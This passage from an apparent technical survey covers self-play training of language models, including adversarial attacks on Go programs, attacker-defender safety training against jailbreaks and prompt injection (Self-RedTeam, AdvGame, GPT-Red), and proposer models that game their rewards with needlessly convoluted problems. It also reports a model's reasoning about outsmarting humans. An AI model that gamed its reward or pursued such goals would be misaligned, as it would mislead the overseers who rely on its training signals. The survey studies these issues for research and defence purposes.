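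The argument for self-play therefore depends on the reasoning benchmarks. Performance collapsed when the model trained against the random player, which suggests that not every reward improves this base model. Scores rose at first and then levelled off when it trained against Mistral or Gemini. Self-play brought larger gains, though these also began to level off in longer runs.

The difference could be due to exploitation, or to Gemini being a harder opponent. The model won none of its recorded games against Gemini at step 16, so at first those games gave it little to learn from, unlike games against a copy of itself. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing the Gemini-trained model against new opponents. If it learned only Gemini's weaknesses, its advantage should disappear.

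### The attacks on Go programs

A program can be superhuman in ordinary play and still be highly exploitable. The clearest evidence comes from attacks on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learns by self-play and searches ahead before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced the main attack. The attacking program, or adversary, trains by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. When it searches, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

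The adversary gets KataGo to surround one of the adversary's groups with a ring of stones, then captures the ring, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe. Human players can easily defend against this, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that the adversaries lose to amateurs despite winning over 97 per cent of games against KataGo. More search did not remove the weakness, since a stronger version of the adversary could still win when KataGo used up to 10 million search steps per move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

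KataGo's developer then added positions from the attack to its training. In the most recent major follow-up, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One was nine rounds in which an adversary and KataGo took turns to train against each other. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer. The original adversary rarely beat any of the defended programs, but newly trained adversaries did much better:

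| Defence | Wins for a newly trained adversary, with 65,536 search steps per move for the defender |
|---|---|
| Attack positions added to training (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries still used the ring attack, and a human player would barely notice the differences in the shape and position of the stones. Another adversary exploited a different weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo, getting it to give away two stones for no reason. This adversary won 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 search steps per move.

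The nine rounds of training did make attacks harder. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's compute, won 81 per cent of games at 512 search steps but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders against them, which limited how many different attacks the defender could train against.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is a cause, because an opponent with the same strength and the same way of reasoning may discourage exploration. A copy that also rates the ring as safe has no reason to attack it, so the mistake goes unpunished. They did not test this directly, and they acknowledge that the fault may lie in deep learning more generally. They suggest PSRO and other population methods as possible remedies.

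### When players need to cooperate

In a game with some cooperation, a player can do well with copies of itself and badly with everyone else, even if neither side exploits the other. For example, two copies could agree on a private code that no other player understands. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* points out that agents learning to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not settle on English. Even unlimited computation would not fix this, because the code works well between copies.

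*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) found a similar problem in the board game Diplomacy, played without messages. Players compete for territory but can support one another's moves. The program DORA, which learned without human data, reached superhuman strength in the two-player version, but its success in the seven-player version depended on the other players. An agent based on human games lost badly against six DORA agents, but a single DORA agent did no better than average against six agents based on human games. DORA had found a stable way of playing that differed sharply from human conventions. One response, used in the 2022 Diplomacy work, is to keep self-play close to human play during training.

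Language models start out knowing human conventions, so they may be less likely to drift. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tested this with GPT-3.5 in a negotiation game. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each has private values for the items, and both get nothing if their final proposals do not match. If X is the value of a player's own items and Y the value of the other player's, its reward is:

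reward = X + λY

With λ = 1 the game is fully cooperative, with λ = 0 each player is scored only on its own items, and with λ = −1 one player's gain is the other's loss. In each round of training, the model played 500 games against itself, then learned to imitate the dialogues that scored above average.

Self-play worked well in the two games that were not strictly competitive, both with a copy of the model and with people. When each player was scored only on its own items, the average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 against a copy and from 0.8 to 4.9 against people. In the cooperative game, it rose from 0.7 to 12.1 with a copy. With people, it rose from 4.6 to a peak of 11.6, then began to decline before the tenth round.

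Self-play worked worst in the strictly competitive game, even though it is the only one of the three that the theory covers. The model learned to reach agreements with itself but did not improve against GPT-4, and it routinely failed to reach agreements with people. The training consisted of ten rounds of imitation, which is very different from an algorithm that converges to equilibrium. Few of these games produced a positive score, so Liao and colleagues also trained the model on games that ended in an agreement worth zero. This rewarded the model for agreeing with a copy of itself, whether or not the deal was good.

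Even the successful models did not learn much about negotiation. After ten rounds, the model reached an agreement with a copy of itself in 91 per cent of cooperative games and with people in 64 per cent. Neither player could have done better without hurting the other in 90 per cent of games with a copy, but in only 38 per cent of games with people. People caused some of these failures, for example by not reading a long message to the end. In the game where each player cared only about its own items, scores against people no longer rose with training once Liao and colleagues excluded games without an agreement. The model had mainly learned to follow the rules and stop inventing items.

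### Attackers and defenders in safety training

Safety training also involves a mix of competition and other goals. An attacker writes prompts meant to get a harmful answer from a model, and a defender should refuse them while still answering harmless requests. Developers often train the defender on a fixed collection of attacks, which it may learn to recognise without becoming safer against new ones. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, instead train one model in both roles. Their method, Self-RedTeam, works as follows:

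1. The attacker receives a request and rewrites it. A harmful request should become harder to recognise, while a harmless one should look suspicious but stay harmless.
2. The defender replies without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
3. A classifier judges whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the defender refused.
4. The defender earns reward for harmless replies, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones. The attacker gets the opposite reward, plus a bonus for preserving the intent of the request.

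The harmless requests are there to stop the defender from refusing everything. Liu, Jiang and colleagues also prove that a defender at equilibrium gives a safe reply to every prompt. They assume that a plain refusal scores zero and an unsafe reply scores less. The defender can always refuse, so it averages at least zero at equilibrium. If any prompt led to a score below zero, the attacker would switch to it, so the players would not be at equilibrium. "Safe" here means safe according to the reward model, which can be wrong. KataGo also shows that a very strong self-play program can be far from equilibrium.

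The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The first four rows show the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better. Both methods also train the model on the original model's answers to preserve its conversational ability.

| Test | Before training | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| WildGuardTest | 16.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| HarmBench | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
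| DAN | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.9 |

On WildJailbreak, training on fixed attacks lowered the attack success rate by 23.7 points, and the moving attacker lowered it by another 13.3. The moving attacker made no difference on DAN, and the model refused slightly more harmless requests. Liu, Jiang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 17.33 per cent over training on fixed attacks. The largest gain, on WildJailbreak, may be somewhat inflated because the requests used in training also came from there. Self-play without the extra practice on the model's own answers took 44 to 48 per cent longer than training on fixed attacks.

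Training the defender alongside the attacker also made the attacks more varied. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86.3 per cent of its attacks used the same tactic, whereas in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent.

The defender was still far from secure. X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several turns of conversation, succeeded 66 per cent of the time against the trained 14B model, down from 76 per cent. The success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly refines a single prompt, fell from 21.8 to 10.8 per cent. Tseng and colleagues beat the defended Go programs by training new attackers against them. X-Teaming and PAIR adapt to the model they attack, but neither trains a new attacker against it.

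Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to both the shared weights and the zero-sum reward. A model that can write harmful attacks is a poor starting point for a safe defender, they argue, and a model trained to be safe may refuse to attack. With a strictly opposite reward, the attacker could also win by making the defender produce gibberish, which neither helps the user nor handles a harmful request well. (Self-RedTeam is partly protected from this, since it scores harm and refusal separately.)

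Paulus and colleagues train an attacker and a defender as separate models in a method called AdvGame. The method rewards the attacker only if the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. They report that the resulting defender resists adaptive attacks better than earlier defended models.

An attacker's attacks can become less varied even when the defender is also learning. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together with GRPO and found that the attacks tended to become more alike, which may leave the defender weak against unfamiliar attacks.

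OpenAI's GPT-Red, the largest system of this kind, uses a population of defenders. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained it with about as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. It specialises in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material a model reads while working, such as a web page or file.

In each training round, GPT-Red may change only one tool result or a small set of files. It tests drafts on one of the defenders before submitting a final attack, and an invalid attack earns no reward. The defender earns reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so it cannot succeed just by stopping work. All the defenders also keep training. Their variety is meant to stop GPT-Red from learning the quirks of only one.

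OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and in July 2026 described the model as its most robust yet against prompt injection. GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, including those trained against GPT-Red's predecessors. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness "remains far from solved".

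## Models that write their own problems

Games have fixed rules, which limit the range of tasks a model can practise on. In asymmetric self-play, the proposer can write any task that the checker can grade. Zhao and colleagues applied this to Python in 2025 with the Absolute Zero Reasoner. A single model writes short programs and then solves puzzles about what they do. The Python interpreter runs the programs to work out the correct answers, so a mistake in the model's reasoning cannot end up in the answer key.

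### One program, three tasks

Suppose the proposer writes this program:

```python
def f(numbers):
    return sum(n * n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 1)
```

It adds up the squares of the odd numbers in a list. For the input [1, 2, 3], the interpreter returns 1 + 9 = 10. The solver can then face three kinds of task:

- In deduction, it sees the program and the input [1, 2, 3] and has to predict the output. Only 10 is right.
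- In abduction, it sees the program and the output 10 and has to find an input. The checker runs the program on the solver's answer and accepts anything that returns 10, so [3, 1] is as good as [1, 2, 3].
- In induction, it sees some inputs with their outputs and has to write the program. For example, [5] gives 25 and [2, 4] gives 0.

For induction, the proposer takes a program from earlier in training and writes a set of new inputs and a message describing the program. In one example with ten inputs, the solver sees the message and the first five input-output pairs, and must write a program that gives the right output for all ten. A program that only listed the five known answers would fail.

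A new program and its input must pass three checks before the solver sees them:

1. The program must run without an error and return something. If the example divided by the length of the list, an empty list would make it fail.
2. The program must not use certain Python modules, such as those that start other programs or read the computer's settings. The banned list also includes the modules for random numbers and dates.
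3. The program must give the same output when the interpreter runs it twice. Otherwise the checker could reject a correct prediction.

The example passes all three checks, but two runs cannot catch every unstable program. A program that returned an unusual result once in 100 runs would still pass about 98 per cent of the time. The checks also don't measure whether a puzzle is worth solving, so the proposer's reward has to do that.

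Training began with one program that returns its input unchanged. The untrained model wrote more examples to fill a store. From then on, the proposer saw six past examples each time and had to write something different from them. Every valid program was added to the store, even if it earned no reward.

The update differs from GRPO because the solver makes only one training attempt at each task. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1. The update subtracts the mean reward for the same role and kind of task, then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the solver gets 60 per cent of deduction tasks right and formats all its answers properly. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.73, so a right answer has an advantage of +0.82 and a wrong one −1.22. A right answer has this advantage even on a task the solver always gets right, which would have no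 effect under GRPO.

### Gains in mathematics from Python puzzles

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding benchmarks and six in mathematics. The overall score is the mean of the coding and mathematics averages. (The figures for Qwen2.5-14B are calculated here from its scores on the nine benchmarks.)

| Starting model | Coding gain | Mathematics gain | Overall before | Overall after | Overall gain |
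|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +3.2 | +10.9 | 39.8 | 46.8 | +7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +2.8 | +13.3 | 42.1 | 50.1 | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | +3.7 | +7.7 | 35.0 | 40.7 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +5.0 | +15.2 | 40.2 | 50.4 | +10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | +3.6 | +22.8 | 40.1 | 53.3 | +13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.1 | +3.4 | 16.0 | 19.2 | +3.2 |

The models improved most in mathematics, although they had trained only on Python puzzles. Six models that other groups had trained on collected coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. Four of those six started from an instruction-tuned model that was already much better at mathematics, so they had less room to improve. The other two started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and gained about 4 points, far less than the 15.2 points gained with Absolute Zero.

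The 7B coder model scored 50.4 overall, compared with 48.6 for Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best earlier model of its size trained without worked solutions. Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained on 57,000 collected problems, but it started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B. That same plain model scored only 46.8 when trained with Absolute Zero, so the coder model's lead depends partly on starting from a coding model.

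Qwen's own instruction-tuned 7B model scored 46.7, almost the same as the plain model after Absolute Zero. On this test, self-play therefore roughly matched Qwen's usual training without using any collected problems. It may have largely brought out abilities that the base model already had. Tests that allow many attempts per problem can help check this.

Zhao and colleagues see the larger gains on larger coder models as encouraging, but some of the 14B coder model's gain may come from showing ability it already had. Before self-play training, it had a lower mathematics average than the 7B coder model (20.2 compared with 23.9) and solved none of the problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. Among the plain models, the gain rose only from 7.0 points at 7B to 8.0 at 14B. Both plain models also got worse on HumanEval+, a coding benchmark, where the 14B model fell from 78.0 to 70.7.

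### How much the proposer has to learn

Training the proposer turned out to matter less than giving it good examples. Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn, using the plain 7B model:

| Version | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 43.3 |
| No induction tasks | 43.8 |
| Proposer sees no past examples | 43.8 |
| Only the solver role trained | 45.4 |
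| Full method | 46.8 |

Without any training for the proposer role, the model still gained 5.6 of the 7.0 points. The proposer changed during this run because it shared its weights with the solver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two roles may interfere with each other when learned at once. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) drops proposer training altogether. A frozen model writes a set of tasks, then alters them to bring them close to the limit of the solver's ability.

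Several additions to Absolute Zero made little difference, including rewards for complex or varied programs. In another experiment, new programs had to build on old ones, but the proposer often returned the old program's result unchanged.

Removing the comments from programs made the solver's results much worse. Zhao and colleagues think the comments contained hints that made some otherwise impossible tasks solvable. Some programs also contained the answer in their global variables, which made the tasks easier than they looked. Removing these variables lowered performance too, so the final version kept them.

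### What the proposer's reward pays for

The proposer's reward depends on how many of 8 separate attempts the solver gets right:

reward = 0 if the pass rate is 0 or 1; otherwise 1 − pass rate

An invalid program receives a reward of −1. Under the formula, the reward is highest for the hardest task that the solver solves at least once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as highest for tasks of moderate difficulty. If the solver makes eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 when one is correct, 0.5 when four are correct and 0.125 when seven are correct.

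A very hard task is a gamble, however, because the solver will often fail all 8 attempts and the proposer will get nothing. To find the average reward, let p be the solver's true pass rate and n the number of attempts. Without the special rule for 0 and 1, the average reward would be 1 − p. The rule changes the payment from 1 to 0 when every attempt fails, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. When every attempt succeeds, the payment would have been 0 anyway. So:

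average reward = (1 − p) − (1 − p)^n

This is highest where its slope is zero, which gives:

n(1 − p)^(n − 1) = 1, so p = 1 − n^(−1/(n − 1))

The proposer's average reward is highest at a pass rate of about 26 per cent with 8 attempts and about 6 per cent with 64. The table gives the average reward at other pass rates.

| True pass rate | Average reward, 8 attempts | Average reward, 64 attempts |
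|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Using more attempts gives a more accurate pass rate but also pushes the proposer towards harder tasks. With only two attempts, the average reward is p(1 − p), which is the variance used earlier to measure how much a solver can learn, and it peaks at a pass rate of one half. At a pass rate of 26 per cent, this variance is still 76 per cent of its maximum. At 6 per cent, it falls to 24 per cent, and a group of 8 attempts would contain no right answer about 59 per cent of the time.

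So with 8 attempts, the reward favours moderately difficult tasks, as Zhao and colleagues intended. A team that increased the number of attempts to get a better estimate would lose this preference unless it also changed the formula.

A reward for difficulty may also affect how a model describes its task. While planning a new puzzle at step 132 of training, the Llama version of Absolute Zero wrote that it aimed to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment". They report several worrying passages from this model and conclude that self-play still needs human oversight.

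The passage is weak evidence of a harmful goal. The proposer is instructed to write a challenging IQ test for a "test subject", and its reward rises when the solver fails, so talk of outsmarting others is close to the task it was given. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often such passages occurred or whether the model behaved differently outside the puzzles.

### Rewards that peak at one half

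Other systems reward the proposer most when the solver succeeds half the time. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one model and train them separately as proposer and solver. The proposer writes problems without an interpreter to supply the answers, so the solver's most common answer counts as correct. The proposer's reward is:

reward = 1 − 2|p − ½|

Here p is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. The reward is 1 if 4 of 8 attempts give that answer and 0.5 if 6 do. Huang and colleagues report that this method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's scores by 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning.

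Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, use a smoother curve based on the variance of the results:

reward = exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² ÷ 0.02)

In SPICE, p is the share of attempts that match an answer taken from a document. The table compares the three rewards, assuming each system makes 8 attempts.

| Attempts counted as correct | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0.04 |
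| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

(R-Zero has no entry for 0 because at least one attempt always agrees with the most common answer.)

Liu, Jin and colleagues compared proposer rewards within SPICE, using Qwen3-4B-Base. A reward of 1 for any mixture of right and wrong answers gave an average score of 41.4 across 11 benchmarks. R-Zero's reward gave 43.6 and SPICE's own gave 44.9. This suggests that it helps to favour problems the model answers correctly about half the time, and not just to avoid those it always gets right or always gets wrong.

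The comparison with Absolute Zero's reward, listed at 40.7, is doubtful. The scores listed for this reward on all 11 benchmarks are identical to those of the complete Absolute Zero system, which trains on Python puzzles instead of documents. The low score may therefore have little to do with the reward.

As in the earlier coin-toss example, guesswork can still produce a high reward. If SPICE's proposer writes a four-option multiple-choice question and the solver guesses at random, the proposer earns 0.68 on average, out of a maximum of 1. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which studies models that use tools to analyse images, similarly argues that R-Zero's reward can indicate that the solver is confused, but not whether the problem would help it learn to use a tool.

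### A proposer that earns more the worse the solver does

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward with no penalty for impossible tasks. The proposer writes instructions for an assistant, the solver responds several times, and a reward model scores each response. The proposer's reward is the negative of the average score, so the proposer gains whatever the solver loses. If the solver's responses score 2, 3 and 4, the proposer gets −3.

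This gives the proposer an incentive to ask for things nobody can do. After 1,000 iterations, one of its instructions was to build a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres with only a 12-litre scuba tank for air. After 1,500, it asked for a new programming language, written in under 1,000 characters. A penalty for moving too far from the original model helps keep the instructions meaningful.

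In some experiments, training still drifted into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when this was clearly unhelpful. The researchers therefore had the original model rate each exchange from 0 to 7 for clarity and usefulness, and added the rating to both players' rewards. Because sensible questions and answers now increased both rewards, the game was no longer zero-sum.

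Kuba and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using GPT-4o to compare the trained model's responses with the original's. When compared with itself, the original model wins about a third of the time and ties or loses the rest. After self-play, the trained model won 40.6 per cent of comparisons with the quality rating and 40.1 per cent without it. A model trained with ordinary GRPO on a collected set of instructions won 40.9 per cent.

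The rating mattered more when self-play started from the GRPO model. With the rating, the win rate rose from 40.9 to 43.1 per cent, and without it, the rate fell to 40.0. The win rate improved most on a set of conversational questions, from 28.7 to 46.3 per cent. Results got worse on a set of typical chatbot requests, possibly because the proposer's instructions were more orderly than those real users write.

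### A document that the solver cannot see

When one model writes both a question and its answer, it can write only about what it already knows, and its mistakes can end up in the answer key. Absolute Zero avoids false answers by using a code interpreter, but this limits it to tasks whose answers a program can check. SPICE instead gives the proposer a passage from a web document. The proposer writes a question and takes the answer from the passage, while the solver sees only the question.

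Hiding the passage from the solver gives the proposer information that the solver lacks, even though both roles share the same weights. The proposer can ask about something the model did not already know. If the solver could also see the passage, it could answer many questions by finding the right sentence.

Liu, Jin and colleagues illustrate this with a passage on the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon. At step 50, the proposer generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which is given in the passage. By step 480, it generated a problem about an alien planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse. The solver had to use the ratio of the moon's and star's sizes to calculate the distance to the star.

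The passage does not guarantee a correct answer. SPICE checks each question's format, but the proposer can still misread the passage or write a question that does not match the answer.

SPICE scored highest of the methods that Liu, Jin and colleagues tested on the same 11 benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed 32B proposer with documents | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
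| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

On OctoThinker-8B, SPICE's score exactly matches the best score from the other methods on 7 of the 11 benchmarks. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so differences of a few points in this table need independent confirmation.

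If the figures are right, a proposer that learns alongside the solver works better than a larger fixed one. With Qwen3-32B as a fixed proposer using the same documents, scores were 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with SPICE. That gap is larger than the 1.4 points gained by training the proposer in Absolute Zero.

Liu, Jin and colleagues also tested later versions of each role against the step-200 version of the other. The step-200 solver's pass rate fell from 55 to 35 per cent as the proposer trained, and the pass rate on the step-200 proposer's questions rose from 55 to 85 per cent as the solver trained. The rise is good evidence that the solver improved on this kind of question. The fall is harder to interpret, because questions with wrong answers would also lower the pass rate.

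Removing the documents lowered the 4B model's score to 40.7, compared with 43.9 in the matching run with documents. Since the model started at 35.8, more than half of the improvement did not depend on them. The choice of documents had a clear effect on what the model learned:

| Documents | Mathematics average | General reasoning average |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.3 | 27.9 |
| General only | 44.4 | 37.0 |
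| Mathematics only | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

Training with SPICE on mathematics documents raised the model's mathematics average by 13.1 points but general reasoning by only 1.9. General documents raised them by 4.1 and 9.1 points, respectively. Much of the gain was therefore specific to the documents' subjects, so people still shape the training when they choose what the proposer reads.

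People can also guide the proposer with a small number of examples. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) extends R-Zero in this way, using about 2,300 or 11,600 examples (1 or 5 per cent of a dataset of 232,000 questions). The solver then trains on a mixture of these and the proposer's questions, filtered to keep those of middle difficulty.

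## When the problem writer games its reward

A problem can be valid and hard but still useless for training. Suppose a proposer is meant to help a solver prove a theorem about triangles but writes a long statement that joins six unrelated inequalities with "or". The solver needs to prove only one inequality but has to find one it can prove, and perhaps one attempt in eight succeeds. The statement is true, and Lean can check the proof. Under Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, the proposer gets 0.875, the highest reward possible with eight attempts, but the solver has learned little about triangles.

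A validity gate does not help here, because the statement is valid. The problem is the proposer's reward, which *Survive or Collapse* (2026) treats as a different part of the loop from the gate. Bailey and colleagues designed Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS) to stop proposers from drifting towards such statements.

### Filters in an earlier theorem prover

SGS builds on the Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), which already had a defence against needlessly complicated problems. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, trained one model both to write conjectures and to prove them. The proposer sees a theorem that the model has already proved, its proof and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related statement. The solver then makes 32 attempts. The proposer learns to imitate only those of its statements that pass three tests:

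- Between 1 and 8 of the 32 attempts succeed.
- The proof uses the lemma that the proposer saw.
- The statement is not among the 20 per cent with the shortest proofs for their length.

The last test, the ratio of proof length to statement length, is meant to catch artificial difficulty. A 50-character statement whose shortest proof has 100 characters gets a ratio of 2, while a 400-character statement with an equally long proof gets 0.25, so the filter is more likely to remove it. Dong and Ma also gave more weight to conjectures that resemble the still unproved theorems, to stop the proposer from settling on one topic.

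The conjectures gave the solver far more to learn from than the original theorems did. At one point in a run with Isabelle, another proof language, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at unproved theorems succeeded, whereas the solver proved at least 47 per cent of the conjectures. In the main Lean run, STP proved 28.5 per cent of a collection of about 89,000 statements. The previous best method, which repeatedly trains a model on its own correct proofs, proved about 13 per cent. Many of the statements were impossible to prove, so STP may have been closer to the highest achievable score than it appears. Dong and Ma checked 20 of the unproved statements and found 13 unprovable, for example because the original problem in ordinary language left out an assumption.

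Some odd conjectures still got through. One from the last round was that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1, although the remainder is always 0. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on a few topics even when the starting theorems vary.

### A guide that scores relevance and clarity

In SGS, the proposer starts from a theorem that the solver has not yet proved, and a third role, the guide, scores what it writes. All three roles start from the same model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, but the guide stays frozen while the other two train. It rates relevance to the target theorem from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundant assumptions as 0 or 1. The ratings combine as follows:

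guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

The highest score is 8. A complexity of 3 or 4 sets the whole score to 0, and the rubric gives a 4 to any conclusion that joins three or more largely unrelated clauses with "or". The proposer's reward is then:

reward = (1 − pass rate) × guide score

The proposer gets no reward for a problem if every attempt at it fails, or if its pass rate is in the top 30 per cent of the batch. The table compares two problems to which neither rule applies, with the guide score rescaled from 0 to 1.

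| Problem | Pass rate | Difficulty alone | Guide score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messy | 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Clean | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

A reward based on difficulty alone is higher for the messy problem, but multiplying difficulty by the guide score gives the clean problem five times the reward of the messy one. A guide score of zero makes the whole reward zero, however difficult the problem is. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) similarly multiplies scores for validity, correctness and structure to reward optimisation problems. It reports better results than with a reward based on the pass rate.

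The guide depends on more outside help than the name "self-guided" suggests. Bailey and colleagues wrote its rubric after a long trial run in which they checked the generated problems for flaws and told the guide to penalise those flaws. The original model formatted its ratings correctly only 54.7 per cent of the time, so they fine-tuned the guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini.

### What happens without the guide

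Bailey and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn and ran each version on the same 3,323 theorems. The versions appear here from best to worst. The limit is the share of theorems that a fitted curve predicts each version would eventually solve.

| Version | Fitted limit | Problems the proposer wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 67.1% | Similar to the targets in form and length |
| No guide | 65.5% | Over 80% end in "or" statements |
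| Frozen proposer | Above reinforcement learning alone | Soon too easy for the solver |
| No target theorem and no guide | No better than reinforcement learning alone | Hard, but no help with the targets |

(The last two limits appear only in relation to ordinary reinforcement learning on the target theorems, with no proposer.)

Fewer than 10 per cent of the target theorems end in an "or" statement. Without the guide, the share among generated problems rose above 80 per cent, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times as long as in the targets. In one example, both versions worked from the same unsolved theorem about side lengths. By round 195, the full method wrote a related problem that assumed an ordering of the sides, which a proof by cases would need, while the version without the guide wrote a convoluted set of alternatives.

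The guide's rubric penalizes "or" statements, so their absence from the full method is weak evidence that its problems were better. The solve rate is stronger evidence, because without the guide the solver proved fewer of the targets at every point in training, even though it had many more solvable problems to train on.

The target theorem matters more than the guide. Removing the guide lowered performance by 1.6 points, while removing both the guide and the target eliminated the entire advantage over reinforcement learning, about 7 points. Without a target, the proposer wrote plenty of difficult problems, but they did not help the solver prove any of the target theorems.

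Freezing the proposer is a simple way to stop it from gaming its reward. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, uses a fixed proposer. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, a frozen proposer did worse than one trained without a guide. The solver quickly mastered the kinds of problem the frozen proposer could write, and then had little new to learn from.

### When the solver stops varying its answers

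The solver can also ruin the proposer's training if its answers become too similar, which reinforcement learning tends to cause. Researchers measure this loss of variety as a fall in entropy. Suppose a solver with varied answers has a pass rate of 25 per cent on a problem. All eight attempts fail only about 10 per cent of the time, so the proposer usually gets a reward. If the solver writes almost the same proof every time, the eight attempts nearly always pass or fail together, and the proposer rarely gets a reward.

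Bailey and colleagues saw this when they trained the solver with CISPO, which computes advantages as GRPO does but clips updates differently. Pass rates clustered at 0 and 1, the proposer stopped learning, and the fitted limit was essentially the same as for CISPO without a proposer.

In the main experiments, the solver learned only from correct proofs of problems with a pass rate of one half or less. Its entropy stayed stable under this setup, and Bailey and colleagues think the supply of new problems helped. They expect that CISPO would need something extra to preserve variety, such as an entropy bonus or a penalty for drifting from the original model.

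### How large the improvement is

To compare methods over long runs, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of theorems solved so far:

share solved = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the number of outputs the models have generated, R₀ is the share solved at the start and A is the limit that the curve approaches. C_mid is the value of C at which the curve has covered half the distance from R₀ to A, and B sets the curve's steepness. If B is 1, the curve has covered three quarters of the distance when C is three times C_mid and nine tenths when C is nine times C_mid. A run can therefore stop well short of its limit, and the rest of the curve must then be extrapolated.

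The fitted limit for SGS is about 7 percentage points above the limit for the best method without a proposer, but its measured lead was at most about 4 points, with twice as many generations. Reinforcement learning alone solved 1,977 theorems, or 59.5 per cent, in 4 million generations. After 8 million, SGS had solved almost 10 per cent of the other 1,346. Even if it also solved every theorem that reinforcement learning did, its total would be about 63.5 per cent.

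Bailey and colleagues emphasise the progress on those 1,346 theorems, which they chose because a reinforcement learning run had failed to prove them. That run's score on them therefore had to be zero. A second run with a different random seed would probably have proved some of them too.

The fit is fairly stable. Removing the last 30 per cent of the data lowered the limit by 1.6 per cent, and fits to random halves of the data had a standard deviation of 1.1 per cent. Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences smaller than 1.1 per cent. The guide's gain of 1.6 points is only a little larger, and these checks do not measure how much two identical runs would differ. SGS also beat STP on these theorems, but only after about 1 million generations.

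### A 7B model against a 671B model

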